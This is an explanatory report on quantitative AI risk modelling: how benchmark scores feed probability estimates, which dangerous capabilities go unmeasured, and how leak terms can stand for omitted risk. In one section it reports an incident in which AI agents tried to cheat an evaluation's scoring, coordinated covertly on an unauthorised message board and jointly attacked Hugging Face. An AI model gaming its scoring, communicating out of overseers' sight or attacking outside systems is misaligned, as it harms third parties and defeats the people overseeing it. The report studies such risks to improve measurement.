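# Catch-all probabilities for dangerous AI capabilities that no benchmark measures

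## How does a benchmark score become a probability of harm?

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how likely an AI system is to contribute to a specific harm, such as a ransomware attack or an epidemic, and how much damage would follow. Most of its evidence about the AI system comes from benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that the system solves. A score or any other measurement used to estimate one of the risk model's quantities is called an *indicator*.

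Benchmarks cover only part of what an AI system can do. An *unmeasured capability* is something the system can do that no indicator in the risk model tracks. The calculated risk leaves out harm from these capabilities and harm by routes that nobody thought to list. This omitted risk is the *remainder*, and a *catch-all probability* is the number a modeller assigns to it. Most modellers assign no number, which has the same effect as assigning zero.

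The omission matters most when someone compares the result with a *risk threshold*, the largest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from aviation, the US rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly set thresholds on capabilities instead, so a test result above a certain level triggers a safeguard without anyone estimating the harm.

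### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers seldom have enough cases of a rare accident to estimate its probability by counting, so they break the accident into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of this technique to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

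The assessor begins with scenarios, each of which specifies who or what initiates the harm, the target and the method. Each scenario contains one or more pathways, which are sequences of steps that end in the harm. If every step must succeed (an AND combination), the assessor multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For example, if an attack has a 0.5 probability of being attempted in a given year, a 0.2 probability of then getting past the defences and a 0.1 probability of then causing serious damage, the yearly probability of serious damage is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.010. If any one of several routes is enough (an OR combination), the assessor subtracts the probability that they all fail from 1. Two independent routes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

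A fault tree traces these combinations backwards, from the harm to the sets of smaller failures that would produce it. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A Bayesian network is more flexible than either. It is a diagram of events and quantities in which arrows run from influences to the things they influence, and each item's probability depends on the items pointing to it. It can represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, that raises the odds of several steps at once. When an analyst enters a new benchmark score, the probabilities downstream of it change.

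All three need somebody to list the events first. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor with well-understood parts, but it fits a general-purpose AI system badly, because people use it in open-ended settings for tasks the developer never specified.

### Nine cyberattacks

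SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, adapted these tools to AI in a set of companion papers in December 2025. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed the classical techniques and argued for combining two activities that AI researchers usually keep separate: mapping the causal routes to harm and estimating their likelihood and severity. The methodology paper describes six steps for doing this: choosing scenarios, breaking each into quantities that someone can estimate, estimating those quantities for a world without AI, choosing indicators, asking experts how the quantities change with the indicators, and combining the answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six steps to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

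The modellers sorted attacks by actor, target and method. They placed actors on a scale from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, which the modellers narrowed to nine. They favoured attacks with a historical record, removed unrealistic or near-identical ones, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably.

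| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Finance, health care and other data-rich sectors | Phishing and business email fraud |
| OC2 | The same sectors | Data theft with purchased credentials |
| OC2 | The same sectors | Phishing and credential-stealing malware |
| OC3 | The same sectors | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Small enterprises in those sectors | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large enterprises in those sectors | Ransomware |
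| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of control systems |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of control systems |
| OC5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage with self-altering malware |

The preference for attacks with a history excludes some novel ones, as Murray and colleagues concede in the methodology paper. For example, an AI agent that attacked self-driving cars with a new kind of worm would not make the list. They defend the choice for a twelve-month horizon because novel scenarios are probably a fairly small part of the whole. This is a judgement about the size of the remainder, but they don't give a number.

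The risk in each scenario is the number of actors multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The modellers broke the probability of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attacks into 14 tactics, including gaining initial access and moving from one machine to another. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack, and they treated each as pass or fail, so the tactics combine by AND, meaning that all of them must succeed. Some tactics split further into techniques, which may combine by AND, by OR or by what the modellers call CHOICE, where the attacker has to commit to one technique. For example, someone stealing data might use a hidden network channel or an insider with a USB stick, but not both, because trying one risks exposing the other. How finely to divide an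 attack is a matter of judgement, and researchers disagree about whether many narrow questions give a better answer than one broad question.

The baseline values describe attackers who get no real benefit from AI. These values come from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the trade press, mostly from the two or three years before the study. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of the nine models. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one reviewer's copy, along with their stated reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three.

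### The two indicators

To connect these factors to something measurable, the cyber report reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. It looked for tests that the best AI systems had not yet mastered, that researchers trusted, and that resembled real attacks, with fixed scoring and tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. Most did not meet these criteria, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another language model to mark the answers.

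Two benchmarks remained, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and each task's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took. In BountyBench, the AI system has to detect, exploit or repair 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them.

Murray and colleagues assigned one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, to every factor they wanted to vary with AI capability. They generally used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for factors that involve exploiting live systems. Some matches were poor. Phishing, for example, depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. They acknowledge the lack of a social-engineering benchmark as a limitation, and assume that skill at the available tasks gives some indication of skill at the untested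 ones.

The indicators had not changed by September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, were still describing the December 2025 risk models with Cybench and BountyBench as the main inputs. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that several groups were building harder tests. One of them, the company Irregular, has a new benchmark that covers tasks such as running code on a remote machine and reaching a restricted network. Once AI systems solve every task in a benchmark, a stronger system scores no higher than a weaker one, so a risk model that relies on the score cannot distinguish them.

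### Asking the experts

There is no data on how often criminals succeed with an AI system of a given score, so SaferAI used *elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. It had piloted this in March 2025 on a single step, the creation of malware by a criminal group attacking a large company. The pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, experts estimated how likely the group would be to create the malware if that were the hardest task the AI system could solve.

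The experts started from a baseline probability of 25 percent without AI. They estimated 30 to 35 percent with the AI systems of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a system that had mastered Cybench. Only seven people answered every question, their answers varied widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The ranges are therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as estimates of the true probabilities.

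Both the pilot and the later cyber study followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first answer alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. In the cyber study, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Asking for the range this way is meant to curb overconfidence.

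The procedure is slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the full study, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario of ransomware against small enterprises has ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates twice. SaferAI used estimates from human experts for that scenario only. For the others, it prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

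### From answers to a total

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer calculates the result many times with different inputs. The modellers first fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use a curve with mean (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is its peak. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and uses the network to calculate expected annual damage. The results of many rounds form a distribution, which an analyst can use to make statements such as "we are 90 percent confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

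The estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI systems of late 2025, and rose much further with a hypothetical system that had mastered both benchmarks. The authors call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That caution is justified, because the results vary with the source of the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The increase in total risk based on the experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the language model's. Even the *known risk*, the part computed from listed pathways, therefore depends heavily on who provides the estimates.

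### A capability without an indicator

The two benchmark scores are the only facts about an AI system that enter SaferAI's networks. Two systems with equal scores therefore receive the same risk estimate, even if one is far better at talking employees into giving up their passwords. SaferAI encouraged the experts to consider what else a system could probably do if it could solve a given task, so their answers give some weight to skills that usually accompany a score, but none to a skill that is unexpectedly strong in a particular system. The networks also exclude harm from unlisted causes, because the modellers set the leak term, which would allow for such causes, to zero for simplicity.

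Researchers can estimate the risk from a dangerous capability before anyone has a test for it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from a capability instead of a benchmark score. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write exploits that spread without user action and take control of widely used software. The median probability of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled under that assumption. The sample was small and the researchers stress the uncertainty, but they think the result is reason enough for AI companies to start testing for the capability.

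An invented example makes the gap easier to see; none of its numbers describes a real system. Suppose that a developer's risk model lists three independent pathways by which a new AI system could contribute to a stated harm within a year, with probabilities of 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004. The known risk is the probability that at least one of them occurs:

1 − 0.990 × 0.994 × 0.996 = 0.0199

The developer's risk threshold is 0.03, so the system passes.

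A higher benchmark score can raise the known risk. In this example, the first pathway is the attack described earlier, with step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If a higher score leads the experts to raise the chance of getting past the defences from 0.2 to 0.3, the pathway's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.015, and the known risk rises from 0.0199 to 0.0248. A fourth pathway that depends on an unmeasured capability would not change the known risk. If its yearly probability were above about 0.0103, the true risk would be over the threshold, but with the original scores the known risk would still be 0.0199 and the system would still pass.

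## Which dangerous capabilities go unmeasured?

The fourth pathway in the invented example depends on a capability that no indicator tracks. A real capability can end up in this position for any of four reasons:

- Researchers have named it but have no test for it. The study of AI-enabled worms dealt with a capability of this kind.
- Tests cover only a neighbouring skill. For example, written questions about biology stand in for the ability to carry out an experiment. The risk model then has a number for the step, but the evidence behind the number concerns a different skill.
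- It appears only when skills, tools or many AI agents combine. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Each part may have its own test and a reassuring score, yet Murray and colleagues warn that a capability can pose little risk alone and a serious one together with another.
- Nobody has thought of it. The only examples are past ones, because a capability leaves this group as soon as someone describes it.

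A capability can fit more than one of these descriptions. The way modellers break up an attack can also create gaps. Murray and colleagues point out that experts who judge a step as a whole draw on everything they know about how attackers achieve it. Once the modellers split the step into specific routes, they inevitably miss some real ones.

### Saturated and inaccurate benchmarks

A benchmark can also mislead a modeller about a capability it does test. The best AI systems may score close to the maximum, either because they have improved or because they trained on the benchmark's own data. The questions or marking may also be faulty.

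In all these situations, the risk model already has a quantity for the capability, but its value is wrong or vague. In the invented example, a faulty benchmark might lead experts to put the chance of getting past the defences at 0.2 when it is really 0.3. A modeller who suspects this can widen the range around 0.2 or look for a better benchmark. Neither remedy helps with a pathway that is missing from the model, because it has no value to correct.

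Testing through a neighbouring skill is the closest of the four cases to an inaccurate benchmark, though the benchmark itself may be sound. A biology test can measure knowledge accurately and still give little evidence of whether a beginner using the AI system could keep cells alive.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Two studies have looked at how much of the field existing tests cover. The broader one, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them with the Rumsfeld matrix, which risk managers use to separate what people are aware of from what they understand.

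| Category | What the benchmarks look for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures, using established tests | 170 | 81% |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but do not yet fully understand | 33 | 16% |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other fields have documented but safety testers overlook | 5 | 2% |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | 1% |

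A typical benchmark in the largest group gives an AI system a fixed list of known hostile prompts and counts how often it responds with a harmful answer. Benchmarks in the second group search for new prompts that produce harmful answers. Perez and colleagues created one of the two benchmarks in the last group by having language models write the test questions. They found behaviour they had not anticipated, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers can now test for sycophancy directly, so it has left its original category.

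Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by searching major AI conferences and preprints for papers that mentioned benchmarks along with words such as "safety", "fairness" or "adversarial". They read the results in batches and stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. Two team members tried out the categories on 10 benchmarks and compared their answers. The whole team then divided up the work, and a second person checked each classification.

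This method is better for finding common weaknesses than for producing a precise count, and Yu and colleagues treat the numbers as indicative only. The sample includes tests of bias and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. The study also counts benchmarks rather than risks, and dozens of benchmarks may test the same risk. The 81 percent therefore describes where researchers have put their effort. Nobody can use it to calculate the share of dangerous capabilities that have a test, because that would require a complete list of dangerous capabilities.

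Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in the review document their blind spots, so a modeller who adopts one often has to work out what it leaves out. The review also found that 143 of the benchmarks rely on a single exchange with a single AI system, which cannot reveal a capability that emerges over many steps or among many agents.

The second study, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), started from the 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies) named in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. It used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks according to which of these each question tests.

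No questions tested evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. Autonomy had 5 questions, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17, and offensive cyber skills had 31. By contrast, more than 100,000 questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. Handling images and other media had the most questions of any capability, with 9,502, but most of these only describe a picture in words. All the other capabilities together had 2,194 labels.

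Some of the published totals differ slightly between tables. The count for hallucination, for example, is 104,640 in one and 106,680 in another, but the zeros are the same in both. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a fair amount of labelling error, and they checked the AI model's labels against human labels on 597 questions. Its agreement with the humans on capabilities, corrected for chance, was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, a sample of that size would contain few if any questions about the rarest capabilities, so the check reveals little about whether the model would recognise such a question.

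The choice of benchmarks matters more than the labelling. Large AI developers often cite five of the six in their public reports, and these five mostly cover general knowledge, reasoning, common sense and bias. Prandi and colleagues added the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, because it is newer and experts wrote its questions. They left out coding benchmarks and the confidential evaluations that developers commission from outside organisations. They also did not include SaferAI's two indicators, Cybench and BountyBench, so the figure of 31 greatly understates the public evidence on cyber skills. Other evaluations may test a capability that scores zero on these six benchmarks. The study is good evidence against treating a long list of general benchmark scores as a safety assessment.

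### Tacit knowledge

A capability can go unmeasured even when thousands of test questions relate to it. Much of what a laboratory biologist knows is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Examples include keeping a sample free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Someone can correctly answer a written question about either skill and still fail to perform it in the lab.

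The best AI systems outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). These benchmarks include the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which consist of factual questions and short computer tasks. To find out whether the same AI systems help beginners do physical work, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

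The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose these systems for their high scores on biology benchmarks and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The researchers mainly measured how many participants completed three tasks that model the central steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

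| Completed all three tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The superforecasters in the table have an unusually good record of predicting events. They and the experts expected AI to more than double the success rate. In fact, four people succeeded with AI and five without it.

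With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The ratio between the two success rates has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people grew cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

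Tacit knowledge explains only part of the gap between benchmark results and laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the people without AI managed it. Assembling DNA went much worse, and there the AI systems often failed at work that can be written down, such as analysing sequences and choosing materials. Biology benchmarks use questions that experts wrote in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer.

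An unmeasured skill can therefore fall short of what the tests suggest. A risk modeller who had raised the probability of producing a virus in line with the benchmark scores would have overestimated the known risk. In another field, the measured neighbouring skill might lag behind the dangerous one, and the modeller would underestimate the known risk. Adding a missing pathway, by contrast, can only raise the probability of harm. An overestimate on a listed pathway may offset a missing one, but a modeller has no grounds for counting on that.

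The trial is also a poor estimate of the most that AI could contribute. The AI systems date from mid-2025, and the participants were beginners who had four hours of training in using them and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate and mention newer systems, built for biology, that make fewer mistakes.

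### Coordination among agents

Some capabilities appear only when agents work together. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, in which each agent was supposed to work alone. The agents found a way to communicate, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the help of a contractor from Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the activity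 against Hugging Face.

The agents had originally been trying to cheat the evaluation's automatic scoring. They shared tools and findings, split large problems into tasks and assigned these to one another. One agent issued about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated further. The investigators closely examined the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

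The investigators judged that there was too much activity to analyze manually in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack, as Mother Jones reported in *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They noticed no cases in which the model lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it. The broad account is therefore more reliable than any detail that depends on the model's reading of the messages.

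According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals that they could not have achieved individually. If so, even accurate tests of single agents would have underestimated what the group could do. An indicator for this capability would have to compare what a group of agents achieves with what the same agents achieve separately.

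Neither of the coverage studies found an indicator of large-scale coordination between agents. The Code of Practice names two propensities involving relations between AI systems, collusion and harmful mis-coordination, and Prandi and colleagues found no questions about either. Yu and colleagues found LLMArena, a benchmark that places several agents in a shared environment and has revealed herding, in which agents follow one another's behaviour. Herding is related to large-scale coordination, but it is very different from hundreds of agents delegating work to one another. Cybench and BountyBench consist of separate hacking tasks, and OpenAI's own evaluation was designed to measure whether agents could find and exploit vulnerabilities. These sources describe no published indicator that had tracked large-scale coordination, though a developer may have had a confidential test.

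Coordination between agents was imaginable, since the Code of Practice had already named collusion as something to assess. There were also early signs. Shivam writes that OpenAI's investigation traced the first notes between agents to training runs in May, weeks before the attack. Murray and colleagues considered incident reports as a possible indicator for their risk models, but in December 2025 they found reports about AI too scarce for statistical use. A count of unauthorised messages between agents could have served as a rough indicator of coordination if someone had kept one.

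### Novel scenarios in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face involved a new kind of attacker and a new method, the coordination of hundreds of agents. It resembles none of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, which all involve human attackers who use AI as a tool. About seven months before the attack, SaferAI had judged that novel scenarios were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

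This does not refute the judgement, which was about how much of the risk is novel. Because SaferAI measures risk as expected damage, a check would have to compare the damage from novel AI-enabled attacks in 2026 with the damage from familiar ones, such as phishing and ransomware. A single incident cannot provide that comparison, and the twelve months do not end until December. SaferAI could also reply that its nine models estimate the risk from people who misuse AI, whereas nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. That is fair, but it means the total from the nine models leaves out this type of cyber risk.

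A year's damage is also a weak test when rare events cause most of the harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk if a few attacks are far more destructive than the rest, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately. Novel scenarios could therefore make up much of the risk even if they cause few incidents and little damage in most years. Ajeya Cotra of METR saw the July attack as such a warning. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a personal impression, not a probability estimate, but she is one of the three people who investigated the agents' behaviour first-hand.

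Even if SaferAI was right, "fairly small" is too vague to settle a decision near a risk threshold. In the invented example, a remainder of about a third of the total risk would put the system over the threshold, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a third is fairly small. SaferAI's judgement also covers only twelve months, so anyone who uses the nine scenarios in 2027 will need a new reason for leaving out novel ones.

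## How can a risk model hold a place for what it leaves out?

SaferAI judges that novel scenarios are a fairly small part of the risk, but this judgement doesn't affect its results because no number in its models represents those scenarios. One way to give them a number comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence.

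Kaplan and Garrick were partly replying to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, who argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any written list is finite, so they would always worry about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. Their reply is most convincing when the analyses being compared leave out similar amounts of risk. A developer deciding whether to replace an old AI system with a new one has much more experience of the old one, so the analyses of the two systems probably leave out different amounts.

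Their solution is to add a row labelled "other" for every scenario not on the list, which makes the list complete by definition. They admit that this looks like a logical trick, but they argue that it replaces an emotional question with a question about probability, which analysts can answer from evidence. Analysts always know at least that no scenario in "other" has happened yet, because they would have listed it if it had.

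Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much a period without unlisted accidents should count. Suppose an analyst considers it equally likely that such accidents happen on average once in 10 years or once in 100 years. The probability of ten years without one is about 0.37 at the higher rate and 0.90 at the lower rate. After ten such years, the analyst should therefore reduce the probability of the higher rate from 0.5 to about 0.29.

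However, if analysts move every accident from "other" to the list, the count for "other" will always be zero, no matter how often unlisted accidents happen. It would be fairer to compare each accident with the list as it stood beforehand. If SaferAI's nine scenarios had been a list of all cyber risks from AI, the attack on Hugging Face would count as a miss. Experience also transfers poorly between AI systems. Kaplan and Garrick pool the records of similar power plants, but a year without accidents from one AI system is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

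Nearly four decades later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He recommended more thorough models that include recovery after an accident, failures of nearby infrastructure and sabotage, among other things. A longer list of scenarios leaves less out, but the model still needs a probability for "other".

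### The leak term

In a Bayesian network, a leak term does the job of the "other" row. It is the probability that an event happens although none of its listed causes produced it. Modellers usually add it to a noisy-OR gate, which combines several possible causes of one event. The gate is "noisy" because a cause can be present and still fail to produce the event. If pⱼ is the probability that cause j, when present, is enough by itself, and λ is the leak, the probability of the event when all n causes are present is:

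P = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Provan (2013) points out in *Abstraction in Belief Networks* that the leak behaves like one more cause that is always present. An absent cause drops out of the formula, so if all the listed causes are absent, the probability equals λ.

Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, gives an example from a network for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. Late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn can each make a tree grow late in the season. A plant pathologist originally estimated the probability of late growth for all eight combinations of these causes. A leaky noisy-OR gate would have needed only four numbers, one for each cause and a probability of 0.1 for late growth when none of the three is present.

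An orchardist can check the 0.1 by counting how many trees grow late without any of the three causes. The leak may also cover influences the modeller knows about but leaves out. In medical networks, for example, it can stand for variables that are hard to estimate from the available data, according to *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019). A modeller of catastrophic AI risk can use the same formula but has no comparable cases to count, so they have to set λ another way.

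SaferAI set this catch-all term to zero for both OR and AND gates in its December 2025 models. Murray and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that the term is important, and they do not claim to have included every path to a successful attack.

### How much a small leak matters

In the invented example, three pathways with probabilities of 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004 give a known risk of 0.0199. A leak of 0.01 raises the total to:

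1 − 0.99 × 0.990 × 0.994 × 0.996 = 0.0297

The system still passes the risk threshold of 0.03, but only just, and the leak accounts for a third of the total. Its share grows as the known risk falls:

| Known risk | Total with a leak of 0.01 | Share due to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0199 | 0.0297 | 33% |
| 0.0010 | 0.0110 | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 99% |

When the known risk is 0.0001, almost all of the total comes from the leak probability, which the modeller did not calculate from any pathway. Better estimates of the listed pathways would hardly change the total. A fixed leak also sets a minimum for the total, so if the threshold were 0.01, no system could pass, however safe its listed pathways were.

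Keeping the leak fixed makes safeguards appear less effective. Suppose a developer's safeguards cut the known risk about 200-fold, from 0.0199 to 0.0001. The total risk falls only to about a third of its earlier value, from 0.0297 to 0.0101. A fixed leak is reasonable if the safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for the three listed kinds of attack, because the filter may do nothing against a fourth. It is too pessimistic if the developer restricts the system to a small group of trusted users, because that also makes unlisted attacks less likely. A modeller should therefore lower the leak for general safeguards and keep it unchanged for narrow ones.

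A leak of zero causes a different problem after harm occurs. In the example network, the probability that an unlisted cause was at work is about 0.34 with a leak of 0.01, but zero with a leak of zero, which leaves only the three listed pathways to explain the harm. If investigators then rule out all three, the network has assigned zero probability to something that happened, and Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability from zero. This is why Henrion warns that 0 can have a drastically different effect from 0.01.

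### Missing steps

An omission can also make the calculated risk too high. Suppose the modeller forgot a fourth step in the first pathway that the attacker must also complete, such as turning stolen access into money, and that it succeeds half the time. The pathway's true probability is then 0.005 instead of 0.010, and the total without a leak falls from 0.0199 to:

1 − 0.995 × 0.994 × 0.996 = 0.0149

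Leak terms can also represent this kind of omission. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) defines a leak for both kinds of gate. In an OR gate, the leak is an extra cause that may produce the event. In an AND gate, it is an extra requirement that fails with probability λ, so the modeller multiplies the result by 1 − λ. The forgotten step above is an AND leak of 0.5. Murray and colleagues give no formula for the AND leak they set to zero, but on this definition, setting the OR leak to zero makes the estimate too low by leaving out additional routes, while setting the AND leak to zero makes it too high by leaving out additional obstacles.

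The two errors need not cancel out. Forgotten steps can lower the total by no more than the known risk, while missing pathways can raise it by any amount up to certainty. If the known risk is 0.0001, a single missing pathway can add 0.01, which is a hundred times the most that forgotten steps can remove. The case for a positive catch-all probability is therefore strongest when the known risk is small.

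Forgotten steps also matter less when the estimates come from records of complete attacks. If police records show that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, that figure reflects every obstacle, whether or not the modeller has listed it. A modeller who multiplies separate estimates for each step leaves out the effect of any step they forgot.

### One leak or many

A leak on the final harm stands for complete pathways missing from the model, while a leak on an intermediate step stands for unlisted ways of completing that step. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) describes a network with one permanently active leak node connected to every other node.

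Where a leak is placed in the model matters as much as its size. If a leak of 0.01 applies only to getting past the defences in the first pathway, it raises the probability of that step from 0.2 to 0.208. The pathway's probability rises by only 0.0004, from 0.010 to 0.0104, because the attacker still has to make the attempt and cause the damage. The same leak applied to the final harm adds 0.0098 to the probability of that harm, about 25 times as much.

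Catch-all probabilities for individual steps are easier to judge. An expert on network defence, for example, can form a view of how often intruders get in by unusual routes. But these probabilities cannot cover a pathway that avoids the listed steps altogether. A model may also need a separate catch-all for such pathways, and it can then easily count the same risk twice.

If an expert estimates how likely a tree is to grow late after a warm autumn alone, the estimate already includes the chance that an unlisted cause produces the growth. As Henrion explains, adding a leak then counts that chance twice. To correct this, the modeller divides each (1 − pⱼ) in the formula by (1 − λ). The pathologist gave 0.6 for a warm autumn alone, 0.8 for late pruning alone and 0.9 for both together. With the leak of 0.1, the uncorrected formula gives 0.93 for the combination and the corrected one gives 0.91.

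The correction makes more difference when all the probabilities are small. Suppose each of the three pathway estimates in the running example already includes 0.002 for unlisted causes, and the modeller then adds a leak of 0.002. The correction lowers the total from 0.0218, which includes the same background risk four times, to 0.0159.

SaferAI's models could run into this problem if someone added a leak to every step. Where the modellers asked about a step as a whole, the experts' answers already allow for unlisted routes. A leak is more appropriate where the modellers divided a step into specific routes and asked about each one.

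Double counting can also arise when the list grows. If the leak is 0.01 and the modeller discovers a fourth pathway, they might give that pathway a probability of 0.005. The leak should then fall to about 0.005, provided that it already included the new pathway. But the discovery might also suggest that the original search was poor and that more pathways are missing, in which case the leak should fall by less or even rise.

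Treating leaks as independent can also underestimate the remainder. Suppose an attack has two steps that can succeed only by unlisted means, each with a leak of 0.1. If the leaks are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.01. If one unmeasured capability, such as unusual skill at deception, accounts for both leaks, the probability is 0.1. A modeller can represent this by giving the two leaks a common cause. Murray and colleagues expect a similar effect from under-elicitation, which is when testing fails to bring out everything a system can do. They predict that under-elicitation would influence the result more than any other quantity if a risk model included it explicitly, because it would affect every scenario at once.

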